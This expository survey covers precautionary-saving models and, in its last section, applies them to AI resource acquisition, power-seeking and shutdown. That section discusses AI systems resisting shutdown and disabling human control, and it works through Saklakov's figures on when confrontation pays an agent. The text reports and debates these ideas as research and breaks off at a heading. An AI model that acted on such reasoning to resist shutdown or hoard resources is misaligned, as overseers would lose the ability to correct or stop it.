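The household then finds out whether it has a job, recalculates what its position is worth and compares the result with its earlier estimate. If the result is lower, it adjusts the network to lower its estimate slightly. This is a form of Q-learning, in which a program learns the value of each possible choice directly. The household doesn't know how likely it is to lose its job and never tries to work that out.

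When a household becomes unemployed, V turns out to have been too high. The network cannot correct a single point by itself, so the whole curve moves, falling most near the household's current savings and less at higher levels. This makes the curve steeper just above the current level, so extra savings seem more valuable and the household spends less. The curve also bends more sharply, meaning the value of saving another unit falls faster as savings grow. If a large transfer arrives, the household therefore spends more of it.

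Kaplowitz illustrates this with logarithmic utility and V(a) = g₀ + g₁a + g₂a². The best choice then satisfies

1/c = β(g₁ + 2g₂a)

The table applies this formula, with β = 0.96, to a household whose cash on hand is twice its income. It begins with g₁ = 1 and g₂ = −0.02.

| Change in V | Spending, as a multiple of income | Share of an extra unit spent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.08 | 4% |
| Steeper (g₁ = 1.3) | 0.83 | 3% |
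| More curved (g₂ = −0.05) | 1.14 | 11% |
| Both | 0.88 | 7% |

With both changes, the household spends less than before but spends a larger share of any extra money it receives. A household that only became more pessimistic about losing its job would also spend less, but in Kaplowitz's calculations it would spend a smaller share of a transfer.

The model was meant to explain the gap in the pandemic bank records between unemployed people with low and high earlier savings (0.53 against 0.29). Kaplowitz divided simulated households by their initial assets, let them learn for eight quarters and then gave the unemployed a transfer worth about 78 percent of a quarter's pay. Those with low initial assets spent 0.50 of it, and those with high assets spent 0.34.

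The match is weaker than it looks. The simulation had only 50 households, so the gap of 0.16 is imprecise. The gap was larger when households had been learning for five or ten quarters before they were divided into groups, but after 15 quarters or more it was small and not statistically significant, and in the longest runs it was slightly reversed. By then, both groups spent about half of the transfer. The model therefore explains why people with money in the bank spend so much of a windfall better than it explains why the two groups differ. Some of that spending may also come from small kinks in the network's estimates, which Kaplowitz smoothed out for the graphs of spending rules but not for this measurement.

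The *Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* treats the two models as evidence that learning an approximate value function generally produces such behaviour. But Kuriksha's networks learn a saving rule directly and have no value function, so the two models probably behave alike for more than one reason.

### Not knowing the risk

A saver might also calculate perfectly but be unsure how risky its income is. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Savings under Transition Uncertainty and Learning Dynamics*, studied a saver who does not know how long expansions and recessions last. Expansions actually last 69 months on average and recessions 10, but the saver thinks the averages might be 5 months and 3. It updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule as the months pass.

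During an expansion, this saver fears that it will end soon, so it builds a larger reserve than a saver who knows the true probabilities. In simulations with two different starting beliefs, its spending in the first month was 12.4 and 17.2 percent lower than the informed saver's. As it learned that expansions last, it became less cautious, but it still had the extra wealth, and its spending eventually overtook the informed saver's. Once it knows the true probabilities, it follows the same rule and has the same wealth target as the informed saver, so the extra wealth is left over from its early fears.

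These figures come from an extreme case that Ma and Zhang simulated, in which the lasting part of income in a recession is less than 1 percent of its level in an expansion. The direction of the effect also depends on what the saver wrongly believes. In a recession, a poor saver with the same doubts expects a quick recovery and so spends slightly more than an informed one. A saver who had never considered the possibility of a long recession would presumably hold too little wealth.

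### Larger or smaller reserves

Limited computation can make the reserve too large or too small, but on this evidence it more often makes it too small. The students began by saving too little, and short trials favour low reserves. Spending everything is also hard to improve on by guesswork. In Howitt and Özak's version of the original example, the loss from spending everything is 4.1 percent of consumption, while the average loss from a randomly chosen linear rule is 7.8 percent, so someone who experiments with saving will probably be disappointed and go back to spending everything.

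Experience is also a poor guide to rare disasters, such as the year without income in Carroll's main example. More than three-quarters of his savers would go 50 years without one and, if they learned only from their own lives, would see no reason to prepare for it. Kaplowitz's households behaved somewhat like this. Overall they spent more than optimal savers, but those who had been unemployed more often spent less than others with the same income and assets.

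Mistakes in the other direction are less common in these studies, but they can have larger consequences because they can leave a saver with no finite target. If the interest rate is 4 percent and the saver follows the straight line with m* = 124, a κ of 0.05 makes any surplus over m* shrink by about 1.2 percent a year on average. With a κ of 0.02, the saver spends less than the interest on each extra unit, so the surplus grows by about 1.9 percent a year indefinitely. The saver's preferences may be the same in both cases, and impatient enough for a finite target.

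Howitt and Özak ruled out such lines by assuming that the saver knows they are a mistake. They report that dropping this kind of restriction did not change their results dramatically, so yearly feedback seems to correct most savers who start with a bad line. It may not correct other kinds of learners. In Kuriksha's economy, for example, the descendants of over-savers often kept over-saving and became even richer.

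## Exact conditions for a finite target, 2004 to 2026

Some simulated learners never reached a target because they followed a bad rule, but even a saver who follows the best possible rule can lack one. Carroll's 1992 proof that savers return to a target was approximate. He gave exact proofs in a 2004 working paper, which he kept revising for two decades, later with Akshay Shanker. The 2004 version covered the existence of a target and the claim that total consumption grows as fast as total income. By December 2025, Carroll and Shanker had separate conditions for one saver and for a whole population.

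They also recommend that economists stop using the word "patience" without an adjective. In 1930 Irving Fisher treated impatience and time preference as synonyms, while later theorists usually used "impatience" to mean that βR is below 1. When income grows or shrinks, that condition is neither necessary nor sufficient for a target. Two of Carroll and Toche's savers had a target even though their βR was above 1, because their income was growing. A saver with γ = 2, β = 0.96, a return of 4 percent and pay that falls by 2 percent a year has a βR of 0.998 but no target. If the saver is rich, wealth shrinks by less than 0.1 percent a year while income shrinks by 2 percent, so the ratio of wealth to income keeps rising.

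### Five conditions

In Carroll and Shanker's model, permanent income is multiplied each year by Gψ, where ψ is a random shock that averages 1. The saver can borrow, and has a small chance each year of receiving no income. The baseline has R = 1.04, β = 0.96, γ = 2, G = 1.03 and a standard deviation of 0.1 for the logarithm of ψ. The absolute patience factor Þ is then the square root of 1.04 × 0.96, or about 0.999.

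| Condition | What must be below 1 | Baseline value | What may be missing if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute impatience | Þ | 0.999 | A limit on wealth in money |
| Return impatience | Þ/R | 0.961 | A sensible spending rule, if there is no risk |
| Finite value of autarky | βG^(1−γ) E[ψ^(1−γ)] | 0.941 | A sensible spending rule |
| Growth impatience | Þ/G | 0.970 | An aggregate target |
| Strong growth impatience | (Þ/G) E[1/ψ] | 0.980 | An individual target |

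Return impatience matters because a saver that faces no risk spends a share 1 − Þ/R of its total wealth, including the present value of its future income, each year. In the baseline this share is 3.9 percent. If Þ is larger than R, the saver always prefers to postpone spending. The longer it has left to live, the less it spends now, and with an endless life it would spend nothing.

Autarky here means spending exactly one's permanent income every year. Its value is finite if the discounted utility of doing this forever has a finite sum. This condition always fails if return impatience and growth impatience both fail. The best spending level then goes to zero or infinity as the horizon lengthens, and neither is a usable rule.

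If only return impatience fails, risk can still keep the saver's spending finite. Then R < Þ < G, so income grows faster than the interest rate and its present value is infinite. A saver who faced no risk could borrow without limit, but the chance of a year without income prevents this. With a constant return and β below 1, this case requires a negative interest rate.

Carroll and Shanker's proof that a spending rule exists also requires weak return impatience. This condition holds when the probability of a year without income, raised to the power 1/γ, times Þ/R is less than 1. In the baseline, the product is about 0.07. In an example with a 10 percent chance of no income, the condition fails only if savings lose more than 90 percent of their value every year.

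### One saver and a whole population

The two growth conditions differ only by the factor E[1/ψ], which is above 1 even though ψ averages exactly 1. If ψ is 0.8 or 1.2 with equal probability, 1/ψ is 1.25 or 0.83, so its average is about 1.04.

Carroll and Shanker quadruple the variance of the permanent shocks, which doubles their standard deviation to 0.2. The strong growth factor rises from 0.980 to 1.010, and the individual target no longer exists. Growth impatience does not depend on the variance, so Þ/G stays at 0.970 and the aggregate target still exists.

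Two very rich savers show how both things can happen at once. Each has a permanent income of 100 and assets of 1 million, or 10,000 years' income. Their wages are too small to matter, so after spending and interest each has Þ times their old assets, or 999,200. One saver draws ψ = 0.8 and the other ψ = 1.2.

| | Saver with ψ = 0.8 | Saver with ψ = 1.2 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent income | 82.4 | 123.6 | 206 |
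| Assets | 999,200 | 999,200 | 1,998,400 |
| Assets, in years' income | 12,126 | 8,084 | 9,701 |

The average of the two savers' ratios is 10,105, so each saver would have expected beforehand that its ratio would rise. But total assets have fallen from 10,000 to 9,701 times total income. The first saver's ratio rose only because its income fell, and its lower income also gives it less weight in the aggregate ratio.

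Karl Harmenberg turned this observation into a proof in 2021. He weighted each saver by permanent income and showed that, under growth impatience, the weighted distribution of wealth ratios converges. Total consumption and total assets then grow by the factor G in the long run, as an earlier draft of Carroll's paper had conjectured. This holds even if the interest rate is fixed from outside, as it is for a small country that can invest abroad.

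In 2013 Adam Szeidl found an intermediate condition under which the unweighted distribution of ratios converges. It requires log(Þ/G) to be smaller than the average of log ψ. In the two-saver example, one bad year and one good year leave a saver with a ratio of about 9,803, which is lower than at the start. The expected ratio rises after a single year, but the ratio tends to fall over many good and bad years.

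The next table gives each condition as a factor that must be below 1, for three sizes of permanent shock.

| Standard deviation of permanent shocks | Individual target | Stable spread of ratios (Szeidl) | Aggregate target | Finite value of autarky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.980 | 0.975 | 0.970 | 0.941 |
| 0.20 | 1.010 | 0.990 | 0.970 | 0.970 |
| 0.25 | 1.033 | 1.001 | 0.970 | 0.992 |

At 0.20 a saver has no target, but its ratio still has a stable distribution, so it will not drift to infinity. At 0.25 Szeidl's condition also fails, and the average of individual ratios may grow forever while total wealth stays in proportion to total income.

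With the other baseline values unchanged, the condition for an individual target fails once the standard deviation exceeds about 0.17. That is close to the 0.15 that Carroll found in American survey data before he allowed for errors.

### Fear of losing income fades with wealth

Larger permanent shocks raise the expected ratio only because they sometimes make its denominator very small, as they did for the saver with ψ = 0.8, whose assets had not grown. Carroll and Shanker reject the explanation that larger shocks make the saver cautious enough to accumulate wealth without limit. As in the two-period example, wage risk matters less as the saver gets richer. The saver eventually spends the same share of each extra unit of wealth, 1 − Þ/R, as a saver who faces no risk, and larger permanent shocks do not change that share.

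Whether a very rich saver with constant relative risk aversion keeps accumulating therefore depends on the return, the discount factor and income growth, not on fear of losing income. The exception is when these three factors exactly offset each other, as when βR = 1 and income does not grow. The precautionary motive can then keep the saver accumulating, even though it shrinks towards zero as wealth rises.

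### Death

Permanent shocks create another problem for models of whole populations. If nobody ever dies, permanent incomes keep spreading apart without limit. Mortality can stop this, because new people with ordinary incomes replace those whose incomes have drifted far from the average. Carroll and three co-authors showed in 2017 that the variance of permanent income stays finite if the death rate is above a threshold that depends on the size of the shocks. The threshold is about 1 percent a year in the baseline, and about 4 percent if the variance of the shocks is four times as large.

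How mortality affects accumulation depends on what happens to people's estates. In Olivier Blanchard's 1985 model, survivors receive the wealth of the dead in proportion to their own. If L is the probability of surviving the year, the discount factor falls to βL but the return on wealth rises to R/L. The two changes cancel out in Þ, so the growth impatience condition is as hard to satisfy as it would be without mortality.

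Carroll and Shanker also consider the opposite case, in which the estates simply vanish. For the population, the condition then becomes

LÞ/G < 1

With a death rate of 2 percent and no income growth, Þ could be as high as 1.02. Survivors' wealth might then grow by almost 2 percent a year relative to their income for as long as they live, while wealth per person in the whole population stayed finite. This limit exists because owners die and their estates are destroyed, so it would disappear if heirs inherited everything and saved in the same way.

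### When returns vary

The discussion so far has assumed a constant return. In twelve years of Norwegian tax records, the standard deviation of average returns across people was 14 percentage points on financial assets and 8 points on net worth, according to *The Income Fluctuation Problem with Capital Income Risk*. The returns were also persistent and tended to be higher for richer people.

Ma and colleagues therefore let returns vary, along with discount factors and income. Their saver can be patient for a while, but the length of the patient spells matters. Suppose the yearly discount factor β switches between 0.94 and 1.01. Its long-run value is 0.985 if each spell lasts 20 years on average, and 1.001 if each lasts 100. Ma and colleagues proved that when this long-run factor is 1 or more and utility is positive, lifetime utility is infinite, so the saver cannot rank its plans.

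For wealth to have a stable distribution, they require that

highest saving share × long-run growth factor of returns < 1

The first term is an upper limit on the share of wealth that a saver keeps after spending. It equals (β E[R^(1−γ)])^(1/γ) when relative risk aversion is constant and returns are independent from year to year. The proof that only one such distribution exists, and that every starting point leads to it, also requires some social mobility. Everyone must have some chance of a long period of low income, so that no family stays rich forever.

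*Consumption and Wealth Tails in Heterogeneous-Agent Models* (Hu, 2026) gives an example with β = 0.95, γ = 1.5, an average return of 1.8 percent and a standard deviation of 0.20 for the logarithm of the return. A very rich saver keeps about 97 percent of its wealth each year, and 0.970 × 1.018 is about 0.988, so the condition holds. This saver's wealth shrinks by about 3 percent in a typical year. But it grows in 44 percent of years, and a few savers have long runs of such years. Ten years in a row with returns one standard deviation above the typical level multiply wealth by about five.

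Fortunes that grow by multiplication in this way produce a Pareto tail, in which the share of people with wealth above w is roughly proportional to w^(−α). A smaller α means very large fortunes are more common. Hu chose the average return so that α would be about 1.6, as in Germany. At that value, fortunes above 100 million are about 40 times rarer than fortunes above 10 million, whereas they would be 1,000 times rarer if α were 3.

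Ma and colleagues proved that if wealth in their model has no upper bound, its tail is at least as heavy as some Pareto tail. John Stachurski and Alexis Akira Toda showed in 2019 that with a constant return and discount factor, wealth has a thin tail whenever income does, so unequal pay cannot produce a Pareto tail by itself. When returns vary, a stable wealth distribution can therefore include a few arbitrarily large fortunes.

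### When the rich save nearly everything

Unlike the risk to wages, the risk to returns does not fade as a saver gets richer, because a 20 percent loss is 20 percent of any fortune. Ma and Toda (2021), in *A Theory of the Saving Rate of the Rich*, worked out what this does to spending at very high wealth. If returns are independent from year to year, the share of its wealth that a saver spends approaches

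1 − (β E[R^(1−γ)])^(1/γ)

and if β E[R^(1−γ)] is 1 or more, the share approaches zero. Labour income does not appear in the formula. When γ is above 1, R^(1−γ) is largest in the worst years, so the possibility of heavy losses raises the average and lowers spending.

The table applies the formula to a discount rate of 4 percent and an average return of 3 percent. In the risky case, the logarithm of the return has a standard deviation of 0.20.

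| γ | Share spent, safe return | Share spent, risky return | Growth of wealth in a typical year, risky return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9% | 3.9% | −3.0% |
| 2 | 3.4% | 1.5% | −0.5% |
| 2.5 | 3.3% | 0.4% | +0.6% |
| 3 | 3.3% | 0 | +1.0% |

All these savers are impatient on average, since β times the average return is 0.99, and with a safe return their wealth would stay bounded. With the risky return, the savers in the last two rows spend so little that their wealth grows in a typical year however large it already is, so it has no stable distribution. Precaution removes the limit here because the savers are guarding against losses on the stock itself. Those potential losses grow with the stock, so accumulating more never makes the risk unimportant.

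The share of wealth that the rich spend cannot approach zero if γ is 1 or less, and with a constant return it can do so only if the interest rate is negative, as in Carroll and Shanker's model. Ma and Toda tested whether a share approaching zero is plausible for the United States. In their model, workers earn a safe return, while entrepreneurs hold about 64 percent of their wealth in risky assets with the returns of the American stock market. The share approaches zero when γ is above about 3, but so slowly that at γ = 4 it was still falling at wealth of around ten billion times a worker's monthly wage.

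At γ = 4, entrepreneurs' saving rate also rises towards 100 percent of their income as they get richer. Norwegian data likewise show saving rates rising with wealth. Models with a constant return, discount factor and γ cannot match this, because in their steady states the very rich run down their wealth. In Ma and Toda's model, α falls from 3.75 at γ = 2 to 1.71 at γ = 4, which is close to an American estimate of 1.52.

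The distribution in their model is stable only by a narrow margin. A 40 percent estate tax and economic growth both reduce large fortunes relative to average income. With both included, the long-run growth factor of returns is 0.9991 a month, just below 1. The model takes returns as given, so it leaves out any fall in returns as the rich accumulate more.

### Consumption at the top

In the surveys Hu examined, consumption is much less unequal at the top than wealth. The two would be about equally unequal if the rich spent a steady share of their wealth. The first two columns give α for wealth and consumption in the four countries whose data passed Hu's checks.

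| Country | Wealth | Consumption | Consumption of a household with ten times the wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 2.1 | 3.2 | 4.7 times |
| Germany | 1.6 | 4.1 | 2.5 times |
| Italy | 1.6 | 3.4 | 3.0 times |
| Netherlands | 2.1 | 2.9 | 5.3 times |

(The last column assumes that consumption rises as a fixed power of wealth at the top.)

After Hu corrected for testing several countries at once, chance could explain the Dutch difference. Spain, Finland and France showed the same pattern but failed the checks.

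By Hu's theorem, consumption cannot have a thinner Pareto tail than wealth if the rich always spend at least some fixed share of their wealth. The proof takes one step. If everyone with a large fortune spends at least 3 percent of it each year, then everyone with more than 100 million spends more than 3 million, so at least as many people spend more than 3 million as own more than 100 million. The same is true at every higher level of wealth, so the consumption tail must be at least as thick as the wealth tail.

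The theorem creates what Hu calls the Pareto trap. To prove that wealth has a stable distribution, Ma and colleagues assumed that savers keep at most a fixed share of their wealth, below 100 percent, and so spend at least the rest. This assumption keeps wealth from drifting to infinity, but it also forces consumption to be as unequal at the top as wealth. When Hu chose returns to match the wealth tail in each of the four countries, the model's predicted consumption tail matched none of the four estimates.

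These misses are weaker evidence against the model than the theorem implies, because the theorem applies as wealth grows without limit, while the surveys cover roughly the richest tenth of households. In Hu's calculations, savers whose wealth is a hundred times the average income still spend more than twice the share of it that they would eventually spend if their wealth kept growing. When Hu solved the Australian version in full, α among the richest 1 percent was 5.4, far from the 2.1 the model was supposed to match. This version therefore fails to reproduce the wealth distribution over the range that surveys can observe.

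For consumption to have a thinner tail than wealth, the share of wealth that the rich spend must fall towards zero. It does for Ma and Toda's cautious entrepreneurs, but this is not sufficient, because consumption and wealth keep the same tail exponent α if the share falls too slowly. Hu points to one published model that produces a thinner consumption tail. Its savers get utility from owning wealth as well as from spending it, and the extra utility from owning more falls more slowly than the extra utility from spending more. As they get richer, they therefore save a growing part of any gain.

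## Applying the saving model to AI resource acquisition, from 2008

The savers in these models are households, merchants and business owners. Since 2008, several writers on AI safety have argued that advanced AI systems would accumulate resources too, almost regardless of their goals. Their argument is mostly about why such a system would prefer more resources to fewer. The saving models can show when it would have enough, if their terms have counterparts in an AI system.

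### Why almost any goal calls for resources

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that AI systems with harmless goals could still do harm unless people design them carefully. Omohundro presented the argument at a conference in Memphis in March 2008, using the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. According to the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the robot would try to acquire space, time, matter and free energy, because having more of them helps with almost any goal. It would also resist being turned off, because it couldn't play chess while off.

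In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this idea into the thesis of instrumental convergence. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes a version in which certain means would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an online article on AI alignment, gives a sufficient condition for an agent to use all the energy it can get: for every plan, there is a better plan that uses one more joule. A system that wants as many paperclips as possible meets this condition, and so does one that only wants to keep a single button pressed for as long as possible. If the second system's plan has a 99.9 percent chance of success, it could still build another fortress around the button or store more energy for repairs. Using up one more star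 might raise the chance to 99.99 percent.

The agent guarding the button is in the same position as the hospital that stocks supplies against uncertain demand. More resources always help a little, so how much it acquires depends on the drawbacks of each additional unit. Suppose each unit also slightly lowers the chance of success, perhaps because a larger installation attracts attacks. The table shows how many units the agent would hold under two assumptions about how well they protect the button.

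| Cost of a unit, as a loss in the chance of success | Each unit divides the risk of failure by ten | The risk of failure is 1 divided by the number of units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3 | 32 |
| 0.000001 | 6 | 1,000 |
| 0.000000001 | 9 | about 32,000 |
| 0 | No limit | No limit |

Making resources a thousand times cheaper adds only three units in the middle column but multiplies the stock by about 32 in the last column. A modest goal therefore leads to endless precaution only if the cost of another unit is zero or keeps falling towards zero. Machines that build copies of themselves could lower the cost in this way, because the agent would pay only for the first one.

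### What the theorems prove

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turned Omohundro's argument into a mathematical model. The model's universe consists of separate regions, and the agent may care about only some of them. If extracting resources from a region the agent does not care about yields more than it uses, and those resources make a better outcome possible elsewhere, then every optimal plan extracts resources from that region.

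In the simplest example, each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit to get one unit of energy, then use that energy to change another bit from 0 to 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose there is one region it does not care about, which has 100 bits. If the other regions contain at least 100 zeros, the agent burns all 100 bits, or all but one. If they contain only five zeros, it needs just five units of energy. Burning the rest would neither help nor hurt it, so the model does not determine whether it stops at five.

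That is because this agent has no holding costs, never discounts the future, and cares only about the final state of the universe. The model leaves out the forces that kept stocks finite in the saving models, and the agent's only limit is the number of useful bits.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, studied agents that move between a finite number of states and receive a reward in each. They defined a state's power as, roughly, the reward an optimal agent could expect to collect from there, averaged over many possible goals. To compare goals, they shuffled the rewards among the states. For most of these shuffles, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward does best to avoid shutdown, because shutdown is a single state it can never leave, while staying on usually gives it a choice of many.

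Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that when the discount factor β is close to 1, optimal agents tend to seek power by accumulating resources, to the detriment of other agents. They cautioned that their results cover only optimal behaviour in finite environments and do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. In one of their examples, a move that leads to more power (3/4 against 2/3) is best for only a third of goals.

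In the saving models, the effect of a β close to 1 depends on the return. With steady income, a saver with β = 0.99 has a finite target if its savings earn nothing, while a saver with β = 0.92 has no finite target if its savings earn 10 percent. Theorems that assume a finite set of states also limit how much any agent can accumulate, so they cannot be used to distinguish an agent with a very large target from one that would never stop.

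### Wanting more and wanting everything

Thorstad's main objection is that even if resources are useful for most goals, and agents therefore pursue them to some extent, it does not follow that agents would pursue them to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

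He also points out that Turner and colleagues give no extended argument for the step from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources. He doubts that we can learn much about real systems by shuffling rewards. Suppose designers replaced the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent could enter but never leave. By the same counting argument, most goals would favour entering the network. Either designers have an easy way to make an agent harmless, or the number of goals that favour an action is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

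Thorstad's argument that trained systems would have better values than randomly chosen systems is less secure. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it said it would not, on moral grounds. But the model only described what it would do, which is weak evidence of how a more capable system would act.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the thesis. Tarsney treats an agent as more powerful when it can choose from a larger set of probability distributions over outcomes. For several versions of this definition, he proves that an agent with a randomly chosen goal is at least as likely to take the option that gives it more power. But he proves that no such definition can rank every pair of options.

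His proof uses two options. In an example with ten possible outcomes, the first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25 percent, leaving the others at about 8 percent each. An agent that would be happy with every outcome except one prefers the first option, which makes success certain, because the second would leave about an 8 percent risk of the bad outcome. An agent that would be happy with only one outcome prefers the second option, which gives it a 25 percent chance of success instead of about 11 percent.

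The first agent, which is easy to please in Tarsney's terms, most resembles a buffer-stock saver because it wants power mainly to protect itself against a few bad outcomes. Once protected, it has little reason to take further risks.

Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence predicts behaviour best when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would help with almost any goal. It predicts much less in a world with many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and has drawbacks. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) also say in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that more resources could be useful to a system as a means, depending on the system and its constraints.

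The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems will have random goals, and Thorstad does not deny that resources are useful. Unlike the saving models, neither provides a way to calculate how many resources an agent would want.

### The model's terms

The table gives a possible counterpart for each term of the saving model.

| Term | In an AI system | Where the match fails |
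|---|---|---|
| Income | Money or computing time that operators provide, or that the system earns | Savers in the models cannot change their income, but an AI system might persuade its operators to provide more |
| Consumption | Resources that the system uses up in pursuing its goal | A task may bring no reward until it is finished |
| Wealth | Unspent money, hardware, stored energy, saved results | Computing time that nobody uses is lost at once |
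| Return factor (R) | What a unit invested in hardware, trade or better software becomes next period | The system may be able to raise its own return |
| Discount factor (β) | The weight on later reward, times the chance of still running | The factor in the training algorithm may not describe how the trained system behaves |
| Prudence | Marginal reward that falls steeply when resources are scarce and gently when they are plentiful | Many goals don't have this shape |
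| Holding cost | Storage, upkeep, protection, obsolescence | Some resources, such as solar panels, produce more than their upkeep costs |

The return is harder to estimate for an AI system than for a household. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), from Omohundro's website, points out that a more efficient algorithm requires a one-time use of resources but benefits a system for the rest of its life. Unlike money in the bank, the algorithm is still there after the system uses it. A system that could keep finding such improvements might earn a much higher return than any household, at least until they became hard to find.

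A discount factor is also hard to interpret without knowing how long each step lasts. At 0.99 per step, the weight on a reward halves every 69 steps, which is 69 years if a step lasts a year and just over an hour if it lasts a minute. A system that looks patient within a task may therefore give almost no weight to rewards a month away.

The comparison also assumes that the system acts as if it were maximising a utility function. Benson-Tilsen and Soares made the same assumption and left open when a system with limited ability to plan would start to behave this way.

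### Different kinds of goals

Suppose an agent's reward is the number of paperclips it makes, and each unit of resources makes one. Its marginal utility is then constant, so it has no reason for precautionary saving. It compares one paperclip now with R paperclips next year, which are worth βR. At β = 0.96 and R = 1.04, βR is 0.998, so the agent spends its whole budget as soon as it arrives. At R = 1.10, βR is 1.056, so the agent saves everything. If there is no final year, it never makes a paperclip, because waiting another year is always better.

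A goal that is linear in resources can therefore lead to unlimited accumulation, but not because of precaution. Something similar happens to very rich savers with constant relative risk aversion, whose fear of losing their income fades as their wealth grows.

An agent that cares only about the final state has no reason to prefer an early paperclip to a late one. If the end is 20 years away and the return is 10 percent a year, each unit it saves becomes 6.7 units, so it invests everything and makes its paperclips just before the end. If stored resources lose value instead, it makes its paperclips immediately, provided that they last.

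A deadline keeps the stock finite, but the stock can still become large before it. Take an agent with logarithmic utility, β = 1 and a 10 percent return that starts with 100 and has no other income. With n years left, it should spend 1/n of what it has. If the deadline is 50 years away, its stock grows to about 905 over the first 39 years, then falls to zero by the deadline. If the deadline is 10 years away, the stock shrinks from the start.

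An agent that can fully achieve its goal needs only a limited amount of resources, as the quadratic saver did at its bliss point. Whether an AI system has such a point may depend on how its designers state the goal. An agent that maximises the probability that a button stays pressed never reaches that point, because the probability can always rise a little. If the agent only needs the probability to be 99.9 percent, and the risk of failure is 1 divided by the number of resource units it holds, it needs 1,000 units.

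Even then, a threshold does not make the agent choose a modest plan. Benson-Tilsen and Soares warn that it could also meet the threshold by building another powerful agent to pursue the goal. According to Arbital, an agent can be expected to take only the minimum if it can satisfy its goal with bounded effort in a bounded region of space and time, and if it is penalized for its impact on the world.

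### The chance of being shut down

People can also switch an AI system off. If the system cares only about reward it receives while running, a chance of shutdown makes later reward worth less to it, just as a lower discount factor does. Suppose an agent has β = 0.96, a steady income and a 95 percent chance each year of still running the next year. Its effective discount factor is 0.96 × 0.95 = 0.912. Multiplying this by a return of R = 1.04 gives 0.95, so the agent has a finite wealth target. At R = 1.10, the product is 1.003, so it has no target.

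The next table extends this example. The targets come from Carroll and Toche's formula, with γ = 2 and a 0.5 percent yearly chance that the agent permanently loses its income but keeps running.

| Yearly chance of continuing | Effective β | βR at R = 1.04 | Target, in years' income | βR at R = 1.10 | Target, in years' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.960 | 0.998 | 145 | 1.056 | None |
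| 99% | 0.950 | 0.988 | 23 | 1.045 | None |
| 95% | 0.912 | 0.948 | 5.3 | 1.003 | None |
| 90% | 0.864 | 0.899 | 2.5 | 0.950 | 3.1 |

At a 4 percent return, a 5 percent chance of shutdown reduces the target from 145 years' income to about five. At a 10 percent return, the same chance leaves βR at 1.003, slightly too high for a target to exist. This has little practical effect, because the agent's long-run spending would grow by about 0.16 percent a year and take more than 400 years to double, while the agent can expect to run for about 20.

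The discount is smaller if the agent also cares about what happens after its shutdown. Copies or successors with the same goal might inherit its resources, in which case shutdown would not end the accumulation.

The calculation also treats the chance of shutdown as fixed, although the agent might be able to change it. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, compares an agent that cooperates with one that disables human control. Both earn a reward of r per period. The cooperative agent faces a probability p of shutdown each period, so the value of its future is

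r/(1 − β(1 − p))

The other agent pays a one-time cost C, earns nothing in the first period and is then safe forever, which is worth

βr/(1 − β) − C

At β = 0.99 and p = 0.01, cooperation is worth about 50r and confrontation 99r − C, so the agent gains from confrontation if C is less than about 49 periods' reward. At β = 0.5 and p = 0.05, cooperation is worth 1.9r and confrontation at most r, so an agent this short-sighted would not choose confrontation even if C were zero.

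A higher chance of shutdown therefore has two opposite effects. The next table shows both for β = 0.96. The target comes from the saving model at R = 1.04, and the value of removing the risk comes from Saklakov's formulas.

| Yearly chance of shutdown | Target, in years' income | Most the agent would pay to remove the risk, in years' reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23 | 3.8 |
| 5% | 5.3 | 12.6 |
| 10% | 2.5 | 16.6 |

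An agent that expects its operators to shut it down soon wants a smaller reserve, but it has more to gain from preventing the shutdown. If it succeeds, its target reserve rises to 145 years' income. Resources may also help it resist shutdown, which would give it a reason to hold them that the saving model leaves out.

Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, which greatly favours confrontation. If a failed attempt instead led to immediate shutdown, an agent with β = 0.96 and a 5 percent yearly chance of shutdown would need at least a 47 percent chance of success for an attempt to be worthwhile, even if the attempt cost nothing. In Saklakov's model, an agent whose values make confrontation costly enough never attempts it, however far-sighted the agent is.

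### Upkeep

An AI system's reserves also take work to build and keep. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) considers agents that can do only a limited amount of work. A resource's value to them depends on what it later helps them accomplish and on the work needed to get and maintain it.

One of Sunehag's examples is a chess program with a table of solved endgames. Building the table takes a lot of computation, but looking up a position takes little, so the table is worth building if the program will use it often enough. An agent might similarly save notes, tests or intermediate results for later tasks, though finding and reading them also takes work. Resources may also be unavailable when needed if nobody maintains them. Cells maintain their membranes, and software projects maintain shared storage and control who can access it.

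Upkeep can limit a stock even if the agent doesn't discount the future at all. Suppose an agent can do 100 units of work a day. Its most useful stored result saves it 10 units a day, the second most useful saves 5, the third 3.3, and so on. If each result takes half a unit a day to maintain, the agent should keep 20, because any further result would save less work than it takes to maintain. If upkeep falls to a tenth of a unit, it should keep 100.

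Upkeep alone will not stop the agent from acquiring resources that add more capacity for work than they take to maintain. If each new processor adds 10 units of work a day and takes one unit to maintain, the agent would stop adding processors only if the gains from further ones fell, or if another limit applied.

Sunehag argues that when many AI agents work together, organising the group takes work and can lead to goals that no user assigned, including keeping the group going. Such a group might build up reserves to protect itself as well as to complete its tasks.

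### Where the comparison breaks down

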